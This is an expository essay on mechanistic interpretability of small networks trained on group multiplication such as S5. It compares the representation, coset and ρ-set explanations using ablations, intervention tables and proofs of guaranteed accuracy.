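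They compared the finished network's logits with the characters of all the irreps. The correlation was 0.509 for the sign irrep, 0.767 for the standard irrep, and zero for the other non-trivial irreps. The characters are orthogonal, so the squared correlations add, and the two irreps together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. For a lookup table that gave every right answer the same high logit and every wrong answer zero, these two irreps would explain only 17/119 of the variance, or about 14%.

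The same two irreps account for nearly all of both input embeddings and about 94% of the output matrix. Of the 128 neurons, 119 use only the standard irrep, seven use only the sign irrep, and two are never active.

The algorithm needs ρ(ab), but most of the variation in the standard neurons is something else:

| Part of the activations | Standard neurons | Sign neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of ρ(a) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
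| Entries of ρ(b) | 37.1% | 33.3% |
| Entries of ρ(ab) | 11.3% | 33.3% |
| Remainder | 12.1% | 0.0% |

A share of 11.3% is still much more than expected by chance. The 16 entries of ρ(ab) span 16 of the 14,400 dimensions available to a function of two permutations, so about 0.1% of the variance of random activations would lie there. In modular addition, the useful terms in a + b also made up a small share of the neurons' activity.

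Ablation shows how much depends on this small share:

| Change to the S5 network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(ab) from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the output matrix's 17 directions for the two irreps | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Keep only the rest of the output matrix | 4.80 |
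| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

Uniform guessing among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79. Removing the terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the neurons did not change the loss, although these terms make up most of the neurons' activity.

The standard irrep is clearly essential. The sign irrep mainly makes the network more confident, since a loss of 0.0009 without it means that at most 0.13% of answers are wrong. Confidence falls without the sign irrep because, by the character table, the ten candidates one swap away from the right answer then have the next-highest logits.

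We can check the size of the effect. Keeping only the two characters in the logits cuts the loss by 70%. (Chughtai and colleagues write that removing the other 15% of the logits leaves the loss unchanged, though this seems to be the same operation.) If we scale the characters to match the 70% lower loss and then drop the sign, the predicted loss is about 0.0001. The measured loss is 0.0006, but that measurement included the other 15% of the logits, which probably adds some noise.

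The improvements warrant the same caution as those for modular addition, because isolating ρ(ab) in the activations again averages over all pairs with the same answer. The large increases in loss are better evidence, and they show that the network's answers depend on these two irreps and little else.

### The missing multiplication step

For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues worked out the whole circuit. Write s and t for the signs of a and b. The sign neurons compute terms such as ReLU(s + t), and four of them combine into

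ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

If both signs are +1, for example, the first term is 2 and the others are 0. If s is 1 and t is −1, only the third term is non-zero and the result is −2. (The paper prints this sum with plus signs throughout, which would lose the product, but the output weights it reports have the right signs.)

There is no such account of the 119 standard neurons, which do nearly all the work. Chughtai and colleagues expected them to multiply in a similar way and gave a formula for the product of two numbers that are each −1, 0 or 1:

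xy = ReLU(x + y − 1) + ReLU(−x − y − 1) − ReLU(x − y − 1) − ReLU(y − x − 1).

The main network seems unlikely to use this formula directly, because its neurons have no bias terms to supply the −1. The usual way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices also takes 64 products, which would need 256 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that networks use a more efficient method, such as Strassen's, but applying Strassen's method twice still takes 49 products and 196 neurons. The network must be using a method that needs fewer neurons or is less exact.

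Their most direct evidence for matrix multiplication is that they could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard irrep. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they first projected the activations onto the 16 functions that make up the entries of ρ(ab), which leaves only mixtures of those entries. As long as the mixtures cover all 16 dimensions, some change of coordinates will recover the entries exactly. The result shows that the neurons contain information about every entry, but not that the network computed it by multiplying matrices.

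The evidence for step 2 therefore comes from the neurons' inputs and outputs. The embeddings contain ρ(a) and ρ(b), the activations contain ρ(ab), and the output weights use ρ(ab) in the way the trace requires. But a network that computed ab another way could also have ρ(ab) in its activations. For instance, it might compute which book ends up in each position and then count the positions where c agrees, which produces the standard character without any matrices.

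In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) object that this account leaves the ReLU step as a black box. That criticism seems right for every irrep except the sign. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the matrix multiplication in the same kind of network and also found it only for the sign.

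### Seven groups and fifty seeds

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups. Two were the cyclic groups C113 and C118 (addition modulo 113 and 118). The others were S5 and S6 (the permutations of five and six objects), A5 (the even permutations in S5), and D59 and D61 (the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides). They trained 56 networks, with four transformers and four networks without attention for each group.

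Here, restricted loss keeps only the key irreps' ρ(ab) terms in the neurons, and excluded loss removes them. For the cyclic groups, restricted loss was mostly far above test loss, for reasons that remain unclear. The other groups fit the account better. These are the averages for the networks without attention:

| Group | Elements | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
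| D59 | 118 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 |
| D61 | 122 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.0 |
| S5 | 120 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.7 |
| S6 | 720 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.2 |
| A5 | 60 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 |

Restricted loss was below test loss in all 20 of these networks, but above it in 6 of the 20 transformers. In the worst case, a D61 transformer, restricted loss was 0.38 and test loss was about 10⁻⁵.

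The fit to the logits also varies widely. It is 93% to 99% for cyclic groups, 84.8% for the main S5 network, and 25% to 73% for the other networks on non-cyclic groups. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the low figures to ReLU neurons, which can only approximate the matrix product and so add other terms to the logits. Most of these networks do at least as well without the extra terms, so the key irreps are enough for correct answers. But characters that miss half of the variation in the logits only partly describe what the network computes.

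A high share of explained variance in the embeddings can also mean little. One of the A5 networks learned all four non-trivial irreps of A5. Together, these can describe any embedding apart from a constant term, so the 99% they explain was almost guaranteed. Explained variance is much more informative for the main S5 network, where two irreps cover only 17 of 120 dimensions.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks without attention on S5, changing only the random seed, to see which irreps they learn. Most often a network learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard one, but some learned more. The standard-sign irrep and the two with 5 × 5 matrices appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the one with 6 × 6 matrices never appeared.

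They had expected networks to prefer irreps with smaller matrices and to need nothing larger than 4 × 4. Smaller irreps were more common overall, and networks consistently learned the sign irrep first. But the 5 × 5 irreps appeared regularly, and the standard irrep was more common than the standard-sign irrep, although their matrices are the same size. The preference for the standard irrep is odd because the standard-sign irrep performs better for the same total weight and gives the right answer a lead of 3 over the next-best answer, compared with 2 for the standard irrep. Wu and colleagues later proposed an explanation based on the number of neurons each irrep needs.

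The preference for small irreps may also depend on the training set-up. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger irreps took a larger share of the neurons in networks with squared activations trained on every pair.

The architecture affects how many irreps a network learns. On C113, the networks without attention used 10 to 15 frequencies, while the transformers used three or four. The irreps also varied among the four S5 transformers: two learned the sign and standard irreps, and two learned the sign and standard-sign irreps.

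### Weak and strong universality

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, studying one small network carefully can reveal something about many others. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits appear in every similarly trained network, from weak universality, in which all the networks share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

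They conclude that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. In their view, all networks draw their circuits from the same family, which has one circuit for each irrep, but different networks use different circuits and learn them in different orders. Someone who studied only the main S5 network would have found just two of the six non-trivial irreps. They suggest that studying many networks could produce something like a periodic table of features.

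The evidence against strong universality is convincing, because changing the random seed can change which irreps a network learns. The evidence also doesn't depend on how the neurons multiply.

The case for weak universality is less secure. Some of it follows from the mathematics, since any function on a group is a sum of pieces from its irreps, just as any list of numbers has a Fourier transform. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that each neuron uses only one irrep, but Wu and colleagues found this in every S5 network they examined, and He and colleagues proved it for their simplified set-up. Even so, two networks with the same irreps could use different algorithms, combining their inputs differently much as Clock and Pizza do with the same circles.

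Later researchers have looked for universality at a more abstract level. McCracken and colleagues think the claim that all networks multiply representations has been refuted, and propose that approximate cosets could describe networks trained on both cyclic and permutation groups. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the similar geometry they found across architectures makes the universality hypothesis plausible again, though their evidence covers only modular addition.

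## The coset account and its causal interventions

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network as Chughtai and colleagues on the same task and concluded that it combines many checks on the answer instead of multiplying matrices. On their account, each neuron checks one fact, such as whether the answer moves the book in position 1 to position 5. They tested this by intervening on the trained networks.

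### Permutations that send position 1 to position 5

(From here on, ab means a first and then b, the reverse of the order used so far, because the worked example of Stander and colleagues fits its description only in that order.)

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. The 24 permutations that leave the first book in place form a subgroup of S5, which we call H1. If we apply one of them and then swap the books in positions 1 and 5, the first book ends up in position 5. Doing this with all 24 gives every permutation that moves the first book to position 5, and this set is a coset of H1. There are five such cosets, one for each position the first book can end up in.

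The same set is also a coset of H5, the subgroup that leaves position 5 alone. This time we make the swap first and then apply an element of H5. H1 and H5 are conjugate subgroups, because swapping positions 1 and 5, applying an element of H1 and swapping back gives an element of H5.

The even permutations form a subgroup too, and the odd ones are its other coset. The cosets of a and b always determine the coset of ab, because signs multiply. No other subgroup of S5 has this property, apart from the two trivial ones (the identity alone and the whole group). For example, knowing where a and b each send position 1 isn't enough to work out where ab sends it, because if a sends 1 to 3, we need to know where b sends 3.

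A matched pair of conjugate subgroups avoids this problem. Whether ab sends 1 to 5 depends only on where a sends 1 (given by a's coset of H1) and which position b sends to 5 (given by b's coset of H5). If the two positions are the same, ab sends 1 to 5.

### One neuron

In Stander and colleagues' example, *a* adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron's input if it sends position 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. Likewise, *b* adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if the book it moves into position 5 comes from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The table shows the sums.

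| a sends 1 to | b fills 5 from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The two contributions cancel exactly when ab sends 1 to 5. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zeros, so the neuron is active in only 10 of the 25 equally common cases. ab never sends 1 to 5 when the neuron is active, and does so a third of the time when it is inactive. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in the ten cases where the first neuron's sum is negative, so both are inactive only on the shared coset.

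### From cosets to the answer

There are 25 possible facts of the form "position i goes to position j", and each permutation satisfies five of them. Stander and colleagues found from the output weights that the networks use almost exactly this code. When the neuron for "1 goes to 5" is active, it lowers the logits of the 24 candidates that send 1 to 5 relative to the other 96.

One neuron per fact is enough if all the neurons use the same five values. Any candidate c has five neurons that can count against it. Across these neurons, a contributes each of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 once, and so does b, so the five inputs add up to zero. If c is the right answer, every input is zero and none of these neurons is active. If c is wrong, some inputs are not zero, so at least one is positive, and the neuron receiving it counts against c.

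This circuit needs 25 neurons, whereas Strassen's method would need 196. The main S5 network has only 119 standard neurons, so the circuit's smaller size is a good reason to take the coset account seriously.

The coset account is less complete than the example suggests. Wu and colleagues point out that many other values would also cancel on the coset, including some that leave the sums close to zero elsewhere, and the account doesn't establish that networks learn values that work well. It also specifies little about the exact output weights and leaves out the bias added to the logits, which is large in practice.

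### Coset concentration

Stander and colleagues noticed the cosets in a histogram of one neuron's inputs, which took only a few distinct values. To measure this, they defined the concentration of a function f on the cosets of a subgroup H as

C_H(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group).

A score of 0 means that f is constant on every coset. Treating the whole group as a single coset gives a score of 1, so a lower score means that the cosets of a smaller subgroup give some information about f. If the score for the five cosets of H1 is below 1, they account for more than 80% of the variance.

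S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so the researchers could try every subgroup on every neuron. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, over 99.2% of neurons had a score below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority scored below one millionth. One neuron's score for a 20-element subgroup fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to below 0.00001 after 130,000.

This is the strongest evidence for the coset account. The representation account only requires a neuron to use a mixture of the entries of an irrep's matrices, and most such mixtures aren't constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues give the character of the standard irrep as an example. It reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup.

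The concentrated neurons also carry out the computation. Removing all neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. The median network had 24 neurons with scores of at least 0.00001, and removing them all left the median accuracy at 100%.

### The interventions on 128 networks

Stander and colleagues then made some changes to the S5 networks that should break the coset circuit and others that should leave it intact. They averaged the results over the 128 networks.

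| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 |
| Flip the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flip the sign for a only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Flip the sign for b only | 0% | 22.36 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
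| Add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

All of these results agree with what the coset account predicted. In most cases, the representation account would have predicted the same result, so those results don't count against it.

Swapping the embeddings should break a coset circuit because one embedding stores where a sends each position and the other stores what b brings to each position. But the swap should also break a network that looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in two separately trained tables, since nothing makes the tables interchangeable. After the swap, accuracy and loss are close to the values for guessing uniformly among 120 answers (0.8% and 4.79). The swap probably just gives the next layer inputs unlike those it was trained on.

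Flipping both signs doesn't move the zeros in the neuron's table, so the coset account predicts no change. The representation account predicts the same, because the product of −ρ(a) and −ρ(b) is still ρ(ab). Flipping one sign spoils the cancellation in a coset circuit. In a network that multiplies matrices, the same flip turns ρ(ab) into −ρ(ab), which gives the right answer the lowest score instead of the highest. That would explain an accuracy of 0%, which is worse than guessing.

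The absolute-value intervention is the only one that Stander and colleagues cite against the representation account. In a coset circuit, it lets each neuron respond on both sides of zero, so it should make the checks more reliable. The intervention lowers the loss, which they call "a very strange property" that the representation account doesn't predict.

The rival account does predict it wherever it spells out the multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues found four ReLU terms that combine into 2st, where s and t are the signs of a and b. With absolute values, the same terms give

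|s + t| + |−s − t| − |s − t| − |t − s| = 4st,

which is twice as large. Their formula for multiplying two numbers that are each −1, 0 or 1 doubles in the same way. For the larger irreps they don't say how the neurons multiply, so there the account makes no clear prediction.

The size of the improvement is consistent with a doubling of the right answer's lead. If ten candidates are closest to the right answer, as with the standard irrep, the loss is about 10e^(−L), where L is the right answer's lead over them. Doubling L squares the loss and divides it by 10, which takes 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.9 × 10⁻¹³, close to the measured 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The match is partly luck, since the networks differ in the irreps they use, but it leaves little of the improvement for a special coset effect to explain.

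The noise was meant to test whether zero acts as a threshold. Noise with a positive mean, which activates neurons that should be inactive, did more damage than noise with a negative mean. The same result seems likely in any ReLU network whose inactive neurons carry information, whether or not its neurons respond to cosets.

### Irreps as a by-product of cosets

The two groups agree on more of the data than their conclusions suggest. Stander and colleagues also found that the weights and activations concentrate on a few irreps and that the logits correlate with the characters. But they found neither the matrix multiplication nor any evidence that the embeddings and output weights work as lookup tables for the irreps' matrices, again except for the sign irrep.

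They argue that concentration on irreps can follow from concentration on cosets. For example, suppose a neuron's input depends only on where a sends position 1. The 5 × 5 matrix of a permutation has a 1 in row j of its first column if position 1 goes to j, and 0s elsewhere in that column. The input 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 is therefore a weighted sum of the five entries in that column. These matrices split into the standard irrep and a constant part, and the constant part drops out because the five values add up to zero. The input is then a weighted sum of the standard irrep's entries alone, so Chughtai and colleagues would have counted this as a standard neuron.

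The logits follow the same pattern. If the network scores each candidate c by how many of its five facts are also true of ab, it is counting the books that c and ab put in the same position. This count is always one more than the standard irrep's score for c, so a correlation between the logits and the character is no evidence that the network multiplied matrices to compute them.

Stander and colleagues also compared the output weights of pairs of neurons. The correlation averaged 0.81 for neurons concentrated on the same coset but about zero for neurons whose subgroups were only conjugate, such as H1 and H2, even though such neurons often use the same irrep. So the network seems to organize its outputs by coset and not just by irrep, which the representation account does not explain.

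The argument works less well for other subgroups. Functions that are constant on the cosets of a subgroup usually spread over several irreps. For instance, the symmetries of a pentagon form a ten-element subgroup of S5, and the functions constant on its cosets involve both irreps with 5 × 5 matrices. In the trained networks, neurons for this subgroup concentrated on one or the other, depending on the run.

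Stander and colleagues count this against the representation account, which would describe the same behavior as two different circuits. But it is equally a problem for their own account, because cosets don't explain why a neuron would use a single irrep. They acknowledge that they can't explain this either, and suggest that it may come from training's tendency to increase the right answer's lead over the other answers. The later proof by He and colleagues that training produces single-irrep neurons doesn't involve cosets.

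Each account explains a regularity that the other misses, and Wu and colleagues later combined them. McCracken and colleagues rely on the coset results when they call the representation account refuted. Their criticism seems fair with respect to the missing multiplication step, but the interventions add little to it.

### The same interventions without cosets

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, there are no useful cosets for a neuron to detect, so these networks can't be using the coset circuit.

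| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of both embeddings | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Flip the sign for a only | 0.00% | 17.2 |
| Flip the sign for b only | 0.00% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 0.1 | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 1 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
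| Add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The main effects all go in the same direction as in the S5 networks. Their sizes differ, especially for the noise, but Wu and colleagues trained these networks for fewer steps, and the networks' loss was already much higher before any intervention.

The swap result is the most informative. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so the failure can't come from a difference between left and right cosets. But the networks have separate weights for their two inputs, so exchanging the embeddings pairs each one with the wrong weights.

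The sign flips also have an explanation in terms of waves. Flipping a wave's sign shifts it by half a turn. If both inputs shift, the wave for the sum shifts by a full turn and ends up where it started. If only one input shifts, the wave for the sum at every frequency peaks on the opposite side of the circle from the right answer. The right answer then scores very badly, and accuracy falls to 0.00%, below the 1.9% expected from guessing.

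Wu and colleagues explain the absolute-value result by splitting the ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2, as Yip and colleagues did. The x/2 parts cancel across the neurons, so replacing ReLU with |x| roughly doubles the useful part of the output. The 25-neuron coset circuit has the same property, since the inputs to the five neurons that count against any candidate add up to zero. The split also explains why flipping both signs is harmless, because ReLU(−x) equals |x|/2 − x/2 and the flip changes only the part that cancels. So two of the successful predictions test the same property, which networks with and without cosets share.

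The account that Stander and colleagues tested relies on neurons that are constant on exact cosets, and the networks for addition modulo 53 have no such cosets to use. Even if these networks use approximate cosets, which McCracken and colleagues regard as compatible with the coset circuits in S5, they don't fit that account. If the interventions don't distinguish exact cosets from smooth waves, they are weak evidence for either.

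### When an intervention can decide between accounts

Wu and colleagues conclude that the interventions give neither evidence against the coset account nor strong evidence for it. A failed prediction would have shown that the account was wrong or incomplete, but a successful one favors it over another account only if the other predicts a different outcome.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends, as a general practice, that researchers test an explanation against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The networks for addition modulo 53 serve much the same purpose as the fish, since they are known to lack the mechanism that the interventions were meant to confirm.

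Even precise interventions can support more than one algorithm for the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms on every group of neurons that might hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in several places in the network.

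Stander and colleagues say that the work of Geiger and colleagues inspired their method, but none of the interventions in their table is an interchange intervention. Each one alters the whole network in the same way for every input, so it doesn't test which fact a particular neuron contributes.

Halving the part of every neuron's input that comes from a might separate cancellation from multiplication. In a network that multiplies matrices, this halves ρ(ab) and all the scores, so every answer stays the same. In the 25-neuron coset circuit, the five inputs for the right answer change from all zeros to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The two positive inputs now count against it, for a total of 3, and three wrong candidates have the same total, so the right answer no longer leads.

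None of the three groups seems to have tried this. It would take little compute, since one S5 network trains in about eight hours on a single graphics card. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses the same task, network and training set-up.

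## Explanations tested by proofs of accuracy

Because the results of interventions fitted several explanations of the group networks equally well, Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by converting it into a proof that the network answers at least a certain share of questions correctly. A good explanation should allow such a proof with less computation than running the network on every input.

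The method comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They judge an explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy and how much computation it takes to check the proof. The time spent studying the network and finding the proof does not count, as Gross explained to Filan (2025) in episode 40 of the AXRP podcast.

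Some proofs of accuracy don't require an explanation of how the network works. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, and running it on half of them guarantees at least about 50% if those answers are right. A proof based on an explanation has to guarantee a higher accuracy than this method does with the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Testing all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that uses a little of the explanation only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it guarantees 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations. A proof that also groups small numbers together and assumes the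 worst case among them takes one-sixteenth as many operations as that, but guarantees only 70.2%.

Where an explanation leaves out part of the model, the proof has to assume that part takes the most harmful value it could. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the worst possible values. When they approximated several attention matrices separately, small errors added up to a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless.

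### Four steps from explanation to guarantee

Wu and colleagues wrote a program, the verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them:

1. It builds an idealized network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. It finds a lower limit on the idealized network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each input, it finds an upper limit on the distance to the real network, meaning how much of that lead the real network could lose.
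4. It counts the inputs on which the margin exceeds the distance. Their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the right answer leads by 6 logits in the idealized network. If the real network scores the right answer at most 3 lower and every wrong answer at most 2 higher, the right answer still leads by at least 1.

The verifier's guarantee is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation produces an idealized network far from the real one, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

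For a network trained on S5, the verifier saves computation mainly in the output layer. Testing every input requires computing 120 logits from 128 neurons for each of 14,400 pairs. The verifier still computes the neurons' activations on every pair, but instead of computing the logits, it uses the sizes of the errors in the activations and output weights to bound the error in all 120 logits at once.

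### Five vectors and 25 neurons

The new explanation uses a pattern absent from both earlier accounts. The matrices of an irrep can permute a finite set of vectors, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set. For the standard irrep of S5, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors, v₁ to v₅, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The angle between any two is about 104°. (Four evenly spaced vectors in three dimensions point to the corners of a tetrahedron.) If a permutation x moves position 1 to position 4, the matrix ρ(x) turns v₁ into v₄.

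Here, xy again means y first and then x, so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, 25 in all, though several real neurons may share the work of one. The neurons also share a fixed vector r. Its dot products with the five vectors give five values, t₁ to t₅, which could be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron for the pair (vᵢ, vⱼ) works as follows:

- The input x adds vᵢ · ρ(x)r, which is the value t of the position that x moves to i.
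- The input y subtracts r · ρ(y)vⱼ, which is the value t of the position to which y moves j.
- The output weight for a candidate z is −vᵢ · ρ(z)vⱼ, so an active neuron counts against the candidates that move j to i.

This is the 25-neuron circuit from the coset account, but the explanation now includes the shared values and the exact output weights.

To see what the whole circuit computes, let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This is the identity exactly when z is the right answer, xy. Five neurons can count against z, and their inputs are t_g(q) − t_q for the five positions q. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the score of z is therefore

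−Σ_q ReLU(t_g(q) − t_q).

The score depends on the two inputs and the candidate only through g, so every question produces the same 120 scores, assigned to different answers. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. It lets the verifier find the idealized network's margin for all 14,400 questions by computing it for one.

With the values above, the right answer has a penalty of 0. If g swaps positions 1 and 2, the five inputs are −2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the penalty is 2. If g swaps positions 1 and 5, the penalty is 8. The smallest penalty for any wrong answer equals the smallest gap between two of the values, so the right answer leads by 2 on every question.

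The representation account instead predicts the same score for all ten swaps, because the standard character has the same value on each of them. With these five values, the character explains 53% of the variance in this circuit's scores, and no other choice of values raises that above about 57%. This helps explain why characters fitted many of the networks of Chughtai and colleagues poorly. In their main S5 network, however, the standard character explains about 79% of the logit variance that the sign character leaves over, which is too much for a circuit with a single vector r.

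### How irreps and cosets fit together

The contribution of x to a neuron is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), so it stays within one irrep. It also depends only on which position x moves to i, so it is constant on cosets. A ρ-set neuron therefore has both properties that earlier researchers observed.

A function can have one property without the other. As noted earlier, the standard character has the first but not the second. The function that is 1 when x moves position 1 to position 5 and 0 otherwise has only the second. It is constant on cosets, but its average of 1/5 belongs to the trivial irrep and the rest to the standard one. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must come from a ρ-set.

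For one input to one neuron, the new account just combines the two older observations. It adds relations among neurons, which share r, cover every pair of vectors, and have output weights that match their input weights. These relations matter because all the S5 networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both older properties, but many lacked the full ρ-set structure.

The size of the ρ-set may also explain why networks learn some irreps more often than others. In the standard-sign irrep, the matrices for odd permutations turn v₁ into the negative of one of the five vectors, so the set must contain both the five vectors and their negatives.

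| Irrep of S5 | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Neurons for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (4 × 4) | 5 | 25 |
| First 5 × 5 irrep | 6 | 36 |
| Standard-sign (4 × 4) | 10 | 100 |
| Second 5 × 5 irrep | 10 | 100 |
| 6 × 6 irrep | 20 | 400 |

(Wu and colleagues print 12 vectors for the second 5 × 5 irrep, but their own list of subgroups implies 10. The sign irrep doesn't need every pair and gets by with two neurons and a bias.)

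A network with 128 neurons can fit several copies of the standard circuit, only one of the standard-sign circuit, and none of the 6 × 6 circuit. This matches two results from the 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues, in which the standard irrep was much more common than the standard-sign one and the 6 × 6 irrep never appeared. Wu and colleagues say the whole ranking matches. The match is less convincing in the middle of the ranking, because the first 5 × 5 irrep needs about a third as many neurons as the standard-sign irrep but appeared at roughly the same rate.

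Neuron counts may not be the only influence. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks with polynomial activations learn irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group.

### Guarantees for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different starting weights and applied verifiers based on the ρ-set and coset accounts. They don't describe a verifier for the representation account.

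| Proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | |
| Coset account | 0% | |

Hardly any network had a guarantee close to the average of 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half. The 55 networks that fit the account averaged 91.7%, and they contribute essentially all of the overall average, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%. Ten of these 55 must have had weaker guarantees, averaging between 54% and 77%.

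Testing about a third of the inputs directly would also take 0.75 seconds and would guarantee 34% accuracy. The ρ-set account gives a much higher guarantee where it works, and the coset account gives a lower one. The threefold speed-up is small compared with the theoretical reduction, which approaches a factor of 120 for the largest part of the computation. Fixed overhead probably matters a lot when the whole test takes two seconds.

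In some of the networks that didn't fit, the vector r varied from neuron to neuron, so x and y no longer dropped out of the scores. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck at a poor solution. Their different versions of r still lay in one plane, so some structure remains to be explained.

In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs, much as the modular-addition networks studied by Yip and colleagues approximate an integral. Missing pairs were more common in other groups. For S4, the permutations of four objects, 48% of networks deviated in either way, compared with 78% for A5. Doubling the number of neurons to 256 for A5 had no significant effect.

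The 91.7% average excludes networks that lack either a shared r or a complete set of pairs. Excluding them was bound to raise the average, because Wu and colleagues found these two deviations by investigating networks with poor guarantees, and the verifier's proof requires both properties. A fairer summary of how widely the account applies is that it gives a strong guarantee for just under half of the networks.

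However, the missing guarantees showed Wu and colleagues how many networks they didn't yet understand. The older checks for irreps and cosets hadn't revealed this, because every network had passed them.

### Tight guarantees and empty ones

A tight guarantee is strong evidence for the ρ-set account because it covers the whole computation, including the ReLU step, on every possible input. Any difference between the idealized and real networks counts against the explanation, even if the idealized one performs better. In many ablation studies, by contrast, removing parts of a network counts as a success if the loss falls. In every network that fit, the idealized version had a lower loss than the original.

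The evidence supports a description of the weights, but there is more than one way to word that description. "The irrep permutes five vectors" and "each neuron checks where one position goes" are both accurate for the standard circuit.

For each network, Wu and colleagues generated several automatic labelings of the neurons and chose the best one. This selection does not inflate the result, because the guarantee holds whichever labeling produced it. In an ordinary statistical test, picking the best of several attempts would inflate the result.

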